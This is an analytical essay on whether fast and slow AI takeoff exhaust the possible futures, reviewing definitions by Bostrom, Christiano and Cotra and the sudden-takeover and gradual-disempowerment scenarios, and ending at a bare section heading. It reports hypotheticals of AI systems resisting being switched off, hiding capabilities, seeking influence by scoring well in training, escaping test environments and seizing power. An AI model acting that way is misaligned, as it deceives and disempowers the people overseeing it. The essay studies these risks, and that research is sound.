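# Do Fast and Slow Takeoff Cover Every Way AI Development Can Unfold?

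## The claim that fast and slow takeoff both end in catastrophe

In writing on artificial intelligence (AI), *takeoff* is the passage from AI roughly as capable as people to AI far more capable. Nobody knows how long it would take. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary, considered everything from minutes to centuries. Researchers also disagree about whether people would still be in charge at the end of it. One line of reasoning holds that the first disagreement hardly matters to the second, because people lose control either way. Set out in steps, this two-case argument runs:

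1. Takeoff will be either fast or slow.
2. If takeoff is fast, AI systems will seize decisive power in a short time, against human opposition or before any forms (*sudden takeover*).
3. If takeoff is slow, people will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, with no single seizure of power (*gradual loss of control*).
4. Sudden takeover and gradual loss of control are both catastrophes.

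Therefore, AI development will end in catastrophe.

The argument is valid, which means only that its conclusion must be true if all its premises are. So anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. A critic might deny premise 2 by arguing that developers will learn to give very capable systems the goals they intend, or deny premise 3 by arguing that voters and governments would notice the drift and correct it.

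Premise 1 is that fast and slow takeoff are *exhaustive*, meaning that at least one of them must happen. Unlike premises 2 and 3, it is not a forecast of what AI would do to people. A single realistic course of events that is neither fast nor slow would make premise 1 false, even if premises 2 and 3 were right about the cases they cover.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea behind the fast case dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes Good's next sentence, which calls such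 a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People who fear a sudden takeover worry that the machine would not meet this condition.

Good left the repetition implicit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, makes it explicit. One AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at the AI research needed to create its successor. This is usually called *recursive self-improvement*. Forethought uses the term broadly enough that recursive self-improvement can be under way without any explosion. It includes situations where people still do almost all the work, as well as loops that merely multiply the speed of progress or whose gains quickly taper off.

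Bostrom's model of the process explains why. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter of his book, he treats the rate at which a system improves as a fraction:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving the system further

At first people supply the effort. At a point Bostrom calls *crossover*, the AI system begins to supply most of it, and each gain then adds to the effort behind the next one. Progress speeds up unless the difficulty rises just as quickly. The guide uses Google to illustrate why crossover matters. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the feedback loop makes the next improvement arrive only about 0.05% sooner. If Google's products did nearly all of the work at Google, the same 10% would make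 the company close to 10% more productive, and the loop would start to matter.

AI developers are partway to that second situation. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote with others, cites a report from the AI company Anthropic that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Only thousands of people do frontier AI research today, but developers can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The paper warns that years of progress might then fit into months or less. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports the paper's tentative extrapolation that AI could automate months-long research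 projects by mid-2028. The model requires both the share of research that AI automates and the rate at which further improvements get harder, and the 26% figure gives little evidence of how difficulty will change as the easier improvements run out.

Bostrom calls a takeoff *fast* if it lasts minutes to days, *moderate* if it lasts months to years, and *slow* if it lasts decades to centuries. (Other writers draw the lines elsewhere, or measure economic growth instead.) He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not exclude a slow one. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows how steep the growth would have to be, using a model of Bostrom's in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Intelligence that doubled every two years would need twenty years for the same thousandfold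 gain. Thorstad objects that a short burst of rapid growth would not be enough, because the explosion needs growth to keep accelerating across several such multiplications.

### The two catastrophe stories

In the story of sudden takeover, an AI system begins to build its own successors, which go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone has time to react. Their goals differ from the ones the developers meant to give them, and they can be dangerous without being malicious. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) retells Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, in which a machine's only goal is to make paperclips. It has reason to get rid of people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain material it could use. Such a system has reason to behave well while it is weak. That reason disappears once it has a *decisive strategic advantage*,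 a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, and people get no second chance to set its goals.

Gradual loss of control has no such turning point. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a world in which AI improves by increments and no AI system conspires against anyone. Firms hand tasks and then decisions to AI because competitors that do so are cheaper and quicker. As wages fall, people matter less as customers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens than one funded by taxes on their labour. The firms that gain spend some of their growing wealth on shaping law and public opinion, which makes further changes harder to resist. People end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes meaningfully, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves, though the economy may look healthy for much of this process.

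### How the argument acquired its second case

Early arguments about AI risk relied heavily on fast takeoff. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Tom Adamczewski, 2019) finds that the argument in *Superintelligence* depends on a discontinuous jump in capability, and that several of its claims fail without one. If progress came in small steps, no single system would get far enough ahead of its rivals to dominate them. Developers could correct bad goals by trial and error. Weaker systems would presumably try to deceive people and get caught, which would serve as a warning.

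That dependence gave sceptics an easy reply. Krakovna (2015), a machine learning researcher, complained in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* that sceptics dismissed the whole subject because an explosion sounded like science fiction. She thought an explosion relatively likely, but she would expect general AI to be an existential risk (a threat of human extinction or permanent ruin) even if she knew an explosion was impossible. Companies and governments would still have every incentive to make AI more capable, and a system that reached or passed human level over months or years could still outpace institutions that respond slowly to change.

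Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts then worked out versions of the argument that don't assume the jump. They argue that if AI systems rather than people hold most of the intelligence and power, the systems' values will shape the future, even if those systems are evenly matched with one another. Adamczewski adds that Christiano and Grace seemed undecided on whether the resulting harm deserved the word "existential", so the slow half of the argument at first lacked a firm version of premise 4. Kulveit and colleagues have since supplied one by calling permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe.

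The change may have been less sharp than this history suggests. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that people often confuse progress that jumps with progress that is fast but continuous. A moderate scenario can leave out the jump and keep most of the speed. Even so, the change affects the debate, because a critic who persuades everyone that an intelligence explosion is unlikely, as Thorstad hopes to, has dealt with the case premise 2 covers but must still answer premise 3.

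### Who holds which part

Few authors defend all four premises together. The closest version of the full argument is in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), where Grace reconstructs the standard case from conversations and reading to list the holes in it. The third step of that case says that if most superhuman AI systems that pursue goals have bad ones, the future will very likely be bad. This step rests on "at least one" of two claims, that such systems would destroy humanity rapidly or that they would gradually come to control the future by accruing power and resources.

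Unlike the cases in the two-case argument, Grace's two claims are about how AI systems would prevail, and neither is tied to a speed of takeoff. The rapid route may involve an intelligence explosion, or it may involve destructive ideas that a mind only slightly better than a human one could find. Grace's claims also come after two earlier steps, that superhuman systems will tend to pursue goals and that those goals will be bad. The numbered version above puts all of this in its "if" clauses.

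Premise 1 appears almost word for word in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on states' duty to regulate AI, which says that the literature discusses two scenarios, slow and fast takeoff. Its slow takeoff lasts years, which Bostrom would call moderate. A few sentences later, the paper says that self-improvement might meet diminishing returns, slow down and eventually stop, but only as a reason why a fast takeoff might not happen. A process that stops is not obviously a slow takeoff either, and the paper does not say how to classify such a future.

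Other writers defend only one of the conditionals, or divide the subject differently. Bostrom is the main source for premise 2, and Kulveit and colleagues for premise 3, though they claim a "substantial risk", whereas in the bare argument catastrophe is certain. Christiano's view doesn't fit neatly under either premise. In *What failure looks like* (2019) he says that the stock image of a malicious system quickly overpowering humanity is probably wrong, and offers two alternatives. In one, society gets ever better at pursuing what it can measure and slowly loses the ability to pursue what it cares about. In the other, AI systems that seek influence spread through the economy and then fail together during a crisis from which society can't recover. He expects fast progress to make both worse but is "scared even if we have several years". So in his account a takeoff lasting years, with AI already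 widely deployed, can still end in sudden catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh divides risks by cause into *decisive* ones, where one abrupt event does the damage, and *accumulative* ones, where many smaller harms weaken society until some trigger brings it down. Her accumulative path also ends in a collapse. Together, Christiano and Kasirzadeh give good reason to doubt that slow progress must mean slow catastrophe. Their doubt challenges the wording of premise 3 more than its main idea, since people lose control in their scenarios too.

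### Cases the split may omit

A scenario that avoids catastrophe would threaten the argument's conclusion, but more scenarios that end in catastrophe would do the argument little harm. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) lists several of the latter, including one in which AI systems never dominate the world but gain enough of an advantage to cause a catastrophe.

There is some reason to expect a path outside these two. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say experts disagree on three separate questions: how far current methods can go, how quickly capability rises, and how quickly society changes as a result. The split into fast and slow takeoff addresses only the second. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the gradual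 scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that real societies also organise, resist and fight over new technology, so the path may branch, reverse or jump. He does not show that any of these alternatives is likely, only that the existing scenarios leave them out.

Five candidates recur in the debate:

- **Plateau:** growth in AI capability comes to a lasting end because the science or engineering gives out.
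- **Stall:** law, public opposition, or a shortage of money, chips or energy halts or sharply slows progress that the science would have allowed.
- **Moderate takeoff:** the passage takes months or years, which is too long for Bostrom's fast class and too short for his slow one.
- **Uneven automation:** AI overtakes people in some kinds of work years before others, so that no single date or speed describes the whole.
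- **Normal technology:** AI changes society over decades, as electricity did, and stays under human control, which is the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

A case *escapes* the two-case argument when it leads to neither sudden takeover nor gradual loss of control. A case can fall between the two labels without escaping. For example, a takeoff of eighteen months is neither fast nor slow by Bostrom's definitions, but it is well within the range that worries GovAI. A plateau escapes only if progress stops below the *danger threshold*, the level of capability at which AI systems, alone or in large numbers, could cause one of the two catastrophes.

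A future can also count as a fast or slow takeoff and still be a counterexample to the argument. Someone willing to call a change lasting decades a "slow takeoff" can easily fit the future Narayanan and Kapoor describe into premise 1. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about human control, the argument then fails at premise 3. A future that is a counterexample may still go badly. Adamczewski discusses the misuse of AI by malicious people and a greater chance of war between major powers, and neither danger depends on a sudden jump in capability or on AI systems having the wrong goals.

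## What "fast", "slow" and "takeoff" mean, and when two cases cover everything

Whether premise 1 is true depends on what "fast" and "slow" mean. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* lists about a dozen senses in which people have used the words. The list began with the discovery that people who argued for "slow takeoff" often meant something quite unexpected by it. Three of the definitions in use are precise enough to test the two-case argument against. Bostrom measures elapsed time, Christiano measures world output, and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, measures progress in physical technology.

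### Bostrom's durations

Bostrom measures takeoff from the point when a machine reaches roughly human-level general intelligence to strong superintelligence, a level "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". His scheme, which gave the argument its vocabulary, has a third class between fast and slow, the moderate takeoff of months to years. Two classes would cover every duration if we drew a single line, say at one year, and called everything shorter fast and everything longer slow. That line would also classify a takeoff lasting three weeks, which falls between the "days" of Bostrom's fast class and the "months" of his moderate one. But a transition that never finishes has no duration, so no such line can classify it. Bostrom didn't need to classify that case because, as *Superintelligence 6* reports, he asked how long the transition would take "if and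 when" human-level machine intelligence arrives.

Bostrom's slow class also fits badly with premise 3. He expected that decades or centuries would give governments time to react to each development and let developers test slightly stronger systems without risking everything on the result. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* summarises his view as being that a slow takeoff should be reasonably safe. Someone who uses his definition of "slow" therefore needs other support for premise 3, such as Kulveit and colleagues' view that competitive pressure would weaken the institutions Bostrom relied on.

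### Christiano's test

In 2018 Christiano proposed a test based on world output, which avoids having to judge when a machine is as clever as a person. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. He expects the same pattern at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, or just under 3% growth a year. A four-year doubling needs about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100%. Under this test, a takeoff is therefore slow if the world spends several years in a boom far beyond anything in modern experience before growth becomes even faster. Christiano thinks this will probably happen, though he gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

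History offers him some support. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) searched estimates of past world output for any doubling that happened before output had ever doubled within a period four times as long. It found two candidates. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years, and another such doubling probably occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution did not produce one. But estimates for prehistory are sparse, and there have been very few changes on the scale of farming or industry, so the record is a weak guide to the next one.

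A takeoff that is slow by this test can still be very quick. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI can do anything people do, total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a single year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much (a total of 2 becomes a total of 4). Four years before that year began, AI output was about 1/81 of what human output would be at the start of that year. Over those four years, AI growth alone nearly doubled total output, and ordinary growth in human output completed the doubling. Christiano's test therefore counts this as a slow takeoff, even though AI went from about 1% of the economy to three quarters of it in five years.

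The test also gives a strange result if output grows by 3% a year forever. Output never doubles within four years, so the takeoff isn't slow, and if "fast" simply means "not slow", this permanent ordinary growth counts as a fast takeoff, which nobody intends. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* fixes this with another class, "no takeoff", for worlds in which growth never accelerates to a very high rate, perhaps 30% in a year. It adds that such a world could still contain superintelligent computers.

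### Cotra's yardstick

Cotra finds "human-level" and "superintelligence" too vague to base a definition on, and she prefers to look at AI's effects on the physical world. Her baseline is the average pace at which people have improved batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft and similar technologies over roughly the last 20 years. She supposes that AI able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields arrives in 2028. Her measure is how many years of progress, at that baseline pace, the fields would then make in each calendar year.

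On the fast view, AI research done by AI produces unfathomably superhuman systems within months. Physical technology barely changes during that time, but afterwards these systems need only months, weeks or even days to invent things that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI also speeds up its own development, but this feedback only gets going once machines have also taken over the physical work of making chips and everything else AI depends on. That takes longer, and people outside the AI companies see the effects earlier, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Bostrom would probably call this a moderate takeoff.

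Cotra also describes people who expect no takeoff. They think automated science might speed research up modestly, or might only prevent a slowdown. She suspects that most people who doubt that AI threatens human survival hold this view, including many who expect human-level AI within a few years. If she is right, an argument that begins "takeoff will be either fast or slow" leaves out what most of its opponents believe.

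She gives no numerical cut-offs, so borderline histories are harder to place on her scale than on Christiano's. But her measure has the advantage of bearing directly on power. A country or an AI system with a six-month lead gains little if it can do only six months' worth of weapons research in that time, but could dominate everyone else if it can do a century's worth.

### Speed is different from smoothness

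Much of the confusion comes from using "slow" to mean smooth, or free of jumps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure well above the level expected from past progress, and gives its size in years. For example, a single invention that delivers ten years' worth of progress at the usual rate is a ten-year discontinuity.

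*Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares progress that is both smooth and fast to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the one a millimetre away but the slope is steep. It draws on figures from *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023), which measures takeoff from AI that could readily do 20% of the thinking tasks in the economy to AI that could do all of them. This starting point is earlier than Bostrom's. Even assuming progress without jumps, Davidson gave about a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year and about a 60% chance that it would last less than five. He warned that these probabilities were still very much in flux.

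Advanced AI may even arrive sooner if progress is smooth. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that when AI improves smoothly, each generation of systems can help to develop the next. If everything depended on one late breakthrough, people would have to do most of the earlier work without that help. The essay proposes replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", and argues that policymakers who hear "slow" will think they have more time than they do.

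Whether progress looks smooth also depends on what one measures. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI system whose effective IQ triples every year. An early tripling might result in a paper in a minor journal, while the tripling from 66 to 200 completely changes society.

"Slow" has also come to mean that no single project pulls far ahead of everyone else. This meaning comes from the economist Robin Hanson, whom people often count as a believer in slow takeoff. He rejected the large lead that Bostrom's story of takeover depends on, but he argued that AI could make the world economy double within months.

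### Capability is different from use

A system can exist for years before it changes much outside the company that built it. Davidson separates *capabilities takeoff*, which is how quickly AI improves, from *impact takeoff*, which is how quickly its effects grow in some part of the world. He guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of thinking tasks to being able to do all of them. He guessed that it would take about ten years to go from doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%, assuming that the systems had the goals people meant to give them. Deployment would take longer because new technology usually spreads slowly, workers threatened with replacement resist, and people would hesitate to hand over decisions.

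If the systems had other goals, he expected the order to reverse. Human choices about deployment would limit AI's impact until the systems realised they could disempower people, and the impact could then jump very quickly.

Sarma and colleagues split the process into three stages: a capability exists, people build it into widely used products, and society begins to change measurably. They use these stages to explain why forecasters can seem to disagree when they are predicting different things. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI must take that long, since software spreads almost instantly and very capable systems might help deploy themselves.

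Bostrom measures takeoff by capability, while Christiano measures it by a late effect of diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use. Cotra's measure falls between the two, because developing new batteries and robots requires laboratories and experiments but doesn't require every firm in the world to buy them.

### One history under three definitions

The difference is easiest to see in an invented history. Suppose a company builds human-level AI in January 2028, and by July 2029 the AI's successors are far more capable than all of humanity combined. From the start of 2028, physical technology advances three times as fast as before. World output keeps growing by 3% a year through 2035.

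| Definition | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Time from human-level AI to strong superintelligence | Moderate takeoff, lasting 18 months |
| Christiano | Whether output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one | No takeoff by 2035 |
| Cotra | Years of physical-technology progress per calendar year | Between no takeoff and a slow one |

Bostrom's classification is easy to apply. At 3% growth a year, output rises by less than 13% in four years and takes more than 23 years to double, so by 2035 the world has met neither condition of Christiano's test. If the same growth continued for ever, this would be a fast takeoff under the literal rule and no takeoff under the repaired version. Cotra's yardstick takes some judgement. The world would gain 21 years of technology in seven years, so engineers at the start of 2035 would have the technology people had expected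 for 2049. That is more than a modest improvement in research, but far short of an unrecognisable world.

All three results are correct, because each definition describes a different feature of the same history. Someone who knew only that "takeoff was slow" or "there was no takeoff" would know very little about that history.

In particular, we can't tell from the flat growth figure whether people are safe. Governments may have let AI into the economy cautiously and remained in charge, or something much worse may be coming. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over this point in a written exchange. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of an intelligence explosion, said he mainly expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI killed everyone within seconds. He was willing to deny that a four-year doubling would come first, provided that an AI system consuming the solar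 system in a few days counted as the one-year doubling. He expected normal growth until then because regulators delay even useful products, such as self-driving cars, and because an AI system planning to seize power would hide how capable it was. Christiano's test was designed to capture a disagreement about economic warning signs, and it is much less useful for telling a peaceful 2035 from a dangerous one.

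### The trade-off between premise 1 and premise 3

"Slow" has two natural readings in the argument, and each raises a problem for a different premise.

If "slow" means "not fast", Premise 1 is true whatever happens, because takeoff will either be fast or it won't. But "not fast" includes a passage lasting eighteen months or two centuries, as well as worlds where the passage never happens, either because AI stops improving before it matches people or because it reaches human level and stays there. Premise 3 has to hold in all of these worlds, so people would have to lose control step by step even if AI research ended next year. Some of these worlds might still go badly, but the account in Kulveit and colleagues gives little reason to think the rest would, since it relies on AI becoming a cheaper and better substitute for people in one role after another.

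"Slow" could instead mean a gradual transition to AI far more capable than people. Premise 3 is then much easier to defend, because AI would outperform people at nearly everything by the end, and it is at least plausible that people would have lost a good deal of influence along the way. But premise 1 is no longer guaranteed, because a world where AI never becomes that capable is neither fast nor slow.

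So the argument can combine a premise 1 that cannot be false with a reasonably plausible premise 3 only by using "slow" in a different sense in each. Philosophers call this *equivocation*, and it makes an argument invalid even when each premise is true in its own sense. For example, someone might argue that every car is going either fast or slowly, that fast cars endanger pedestrians, that slow cars hold up traffic, and that every car is therefore a nuisance. The first premise covers every car only if "slowly" includes being parked in a garage, but a car parked in a garage doesn't hold up traffic.

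Probabilities show how much the slip can matter. Let G be a gradual passage to far superhuman AI, N no passage at all, and C catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe if takeoff is not fast is an average over G and N:

P(C | not fast) = [P(G) × P(C | G) + P(N) × P(C | N)] ÷ [P(G) + P(N)]

Suppose, for illustration, that fast takeoff has a probability of 30%, a gradual passage 50%, and no passage 20%. Suppose also that catastrophe follows 90% of the time in the fast and gradual cases, and 10% of the time if there is no passage. The chance of catastrophe is then 67% if takeoff isn't fast, and 74% overall. Someone who applied the 90% figure for gradual passages to everything that isn't fast would put the overall chance at 90%. The error grows with the probability of no passage. If fast takeoff had a probability of 20%, a gradual passage 30%, and no passage 50%, the overall chance would be 50%,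 but the same mistake would still give 90%.

Few authors state all four premises, so it would be unfair to accuse the literature in general of this mistake. The mistake is more likely in summaries and conversation, where "slow takeoff" can mean a specific forecast in one sentence and "everything else" in the next.

### The reply that takeoff was assumed all along

A defender can say that the split was meant only for worlds where takeoff happens. Discussions of takeoff often do assume that it will. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describing a two-by-two grid in which human-level AI comes soon or late and the takeoff after it is slow or fast. Altman was comparing routes to very powerful AI to choose the safest, so he had no reason to include the case where it never arrives.

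This reply removes the equivocation. Premise 1 becomes "if takeoff happens, it will be fast or slow", and a single dividing line between fast and slow makes that exhaustive, because every completed takeoff has some duration. Premise 3 no longer has to cover worlds where progress stops. But the argument now supports only a weaker conclusion, that AI development will end in catastrophe *if takeoff happens*. Reaching the original conclusion requires the extra premise that takeoff will happen, which is a forecast about technology, politics and money and can't be established by definition.

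Sarma and colleagues handle the same problem by telling readers which futures their conclusions cover. Their analysis largely assumes that current investment and improvement will continue. They acknowledge that a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation could each cause a long stagnation instead, but they don't develop that scenario.

The defender also needs to say which kind of takeoff the conclusion depends on. If it depends on takeoff in Christiano's sense, the invented history above falls outside the argument as late as 2035, even though AI has been more capable than all of humanity for six years. That would leave out some of the worlds the defender is most worried about. A capability measure like Bostrom's avoids this, as long as the argument requires AI to complete the whole passage, since AI could reach human level and stop there.

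Even then, the conditional argument is much less of a challenge to someone who expects no takeoff than the original was, because they can accept every step and carry on as before. For people who expect takeoff, it still matters whether premises 2 and 3 are true of the futures they cover.

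## What sudden takeover and gradual loss of control each require

Whether a future escapes the two-case argument depends on what each catastrophe requires. Sudden takeover and gradual loss of control each require four conditions, and a future that fails to meet any one of them avoids that catastrophe. Slow progress alone doesn't rule out sudden takeover, and gradual loss of control can happen even if no AI system seeks power.

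### What AI systems would need to seize power

Whether AI systems can seize power depends on the strength of their opposition. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) likewise argues that an AI system's hacking skills should be compared with the security of its own time, which other AI systems may have strengthened.

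Carlsmith worries about systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power would help those plans, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. He doesn't think a takeover requires superhuman ability at everything. A system can also use one ability to gain others. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, gives the example of a system that is good at AI research and uses it to build the social skills it lacks. But outperforming the best individual is much easier than outperforming the best organisations, especially if they have AI of their own. A system might also need money, computing power, laboratories and factories, and some experiments take time however clever the experimenter is.

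An AI system attempting a takeover may not face united opponents. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), readers argued about the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Some objected that disease and large numbers of local rebels contributed much to the victories. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI system could find human allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war in which it advised one side. The conquests show that a small force can win by exploiting divisions, but they provide little evidence about how large a technological lead an AI would need.

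A takeover requires AI systems that are disposed to seize power as well as able to. Kasirzadeh identifies two ideas behind the usual argument that they would have this disposition. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a very capable system's goals need not include anything good for people. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to protect themselves and acquire resources. Together these ideas imply that a dangerous disposition is possible, but they don't establish which goals developers will produce in their systems.

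In *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that the way developers train AI could produce systems that seek influence. Developers keep the systems that score well, and a system that seeks influence can gain it by scoring well, so developers can't tell it apart by its scores from a system that simply aims to do the job. But because training changes systems gradually, he thinks they may acquire roughly the right goals before they are sophisticated enough for this strategy to work. He doesn't know how often influence-seeking would appear, but he finds it very plausible that it would appear by default.

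People might use such systems even if they suspected the problem. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees much cleverer than people. The chimpanzees will design vaccines or win elections in return for food and entertainment, but they don't care about people and would take power if that got them more food. Carlsmith thinks it would be very hard not to use them during a pandemic, or while a rival country was using its own.

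A dangerous disposition does less harm if people discover it while they can still act. Carlsmith uses the term *warning shots* for failed attempts by weaker systems to lie, escape from test environments or acquire resources without permission. After a warning shot, developers could withdraw the system and governments could change the law. So a sudden takeover also requires AI systems to become able to take over before any such response works.

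The last condition is that nobody of comparable strength stops them. One estimate considered in the 2014 discussion was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano commented that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces. Another reader objected that an AI system could steal what it needed instead of producing it. Christiano thought it more likely that others would confiscate the assets of a suddenly dominant firm, since AI seemed better suited to production than to war. He concluded that very fast changes in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised the world, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such changes.

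A rival protects people only if it is on their side. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human rules the world. Many AI systems could likewise compete with one another and still leave people powerless. The condition therefore has to be that no comparably powerful group, human or AI, *defends people*.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book that if anyone builds superhuman AI, people will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). A review in Lawfare replies that the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give AI the intended goals, whether AI with other goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The difficulty of setting goals affects the AI's disposition, its chance of success depends on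 its ability and its rivals, and the events beforehand determine whether people respond in time.

Because a sudden takeover needs all four conditions, it can be much less likely than any one of them. If each had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 41%. Carlsmith uses similar reasoning for a broader catastrophe, in which power-seeking AI permanently disempowers nearly everyone, whether suddenly or not. In his 2021 report, he used six premises to estimate a probability of about 5% by 2070. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

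### How institutions could stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting firms and choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so an institution that treats people badly enough eventually harms itself. Kulveit and colleagues think this second reason is easy to underrate because nobody has seen institutions that could do without people.

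Their example from the **economy** is a cup of coffee. People in rich countries can reliably buy one because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and because customers have money, mostly from their own work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product, and payments for labour have stayed at about 60% for over a century. If AI does the work, most of the money no longer goes to workers, so firms have less reason to produce what workers want.

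Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do more complex ones, but AI might take over the complex ones as well. Firms could copy a trained system for the price of the computing power, run it day and night, and avoid many of the taxes and rules that apply to employees. The expectation of automation also gives people less reason to train for jobs that may soon disappear. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from simulations by economists, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that people are keeping their economic influence.

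The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people stay rich, perhaps because they own shares or receive a universal basic income, but they direct less and less of the economy. In the absolute version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to afford necessities. Few would deny that the absolute version is a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues regard the relative version as an enormous loss too, because humanity could no longer choose what to do with its resources. Someone who cares mainly about living standards could disagree and so reject premise 4 for the relative version.

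In **culture**, ideas have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that destroyed its believers tended to die out with them, which limited the damage it could do. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, an idea could spread without benefiting anyone. Kulveit and colleagues point to "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. This shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI system to another through public text. But people spread Sydney because they found it interesting, so it is only slight evidence that ideas could spread without people.

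The **state** is the strongest part of the case, because history offers a comparison. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, and political scientists have found that they can become less answerable to the public. AI profits could have the same effect on many more governments. Even dictators today depend on soldiers and police, who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and AI could replace them. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws and explain what they meant. The oil comparison is limited, because Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that established institutions can survive when the state depends less on taxes. But Norway still needed its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, and in this scenario the state would no longer need people in those roles.

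Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another, for example by having the state tax AI companies and share out the money, shifts the burden. Citizens who live on state payments have less leverage over the government, and the government has more over them, just as it comes to need them less. The remedy could still work, but only if the state stays accountable to its citizens for reasons other than needing them.

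This drift becomes a catastrophe if two further conditions hold. Competition between firms and between countries must keep it going even when people dislike the results, and people must be unable to reverse it later. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagines that people have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. People then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI employees could stop anyone who tried to dismiss them. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the AI systems don't have to resist, because people could lose the skills, money and political influence they would need to take the work back. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI as it spreads, so they would reject the second condition.

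This story also requires AI that can do a very wide range of jobs. If AI were brilliant at programming but couldn't grow food, nurse patients or patrol a street, employers and governments would still need many people.

### A breakdown is different from a loss of control

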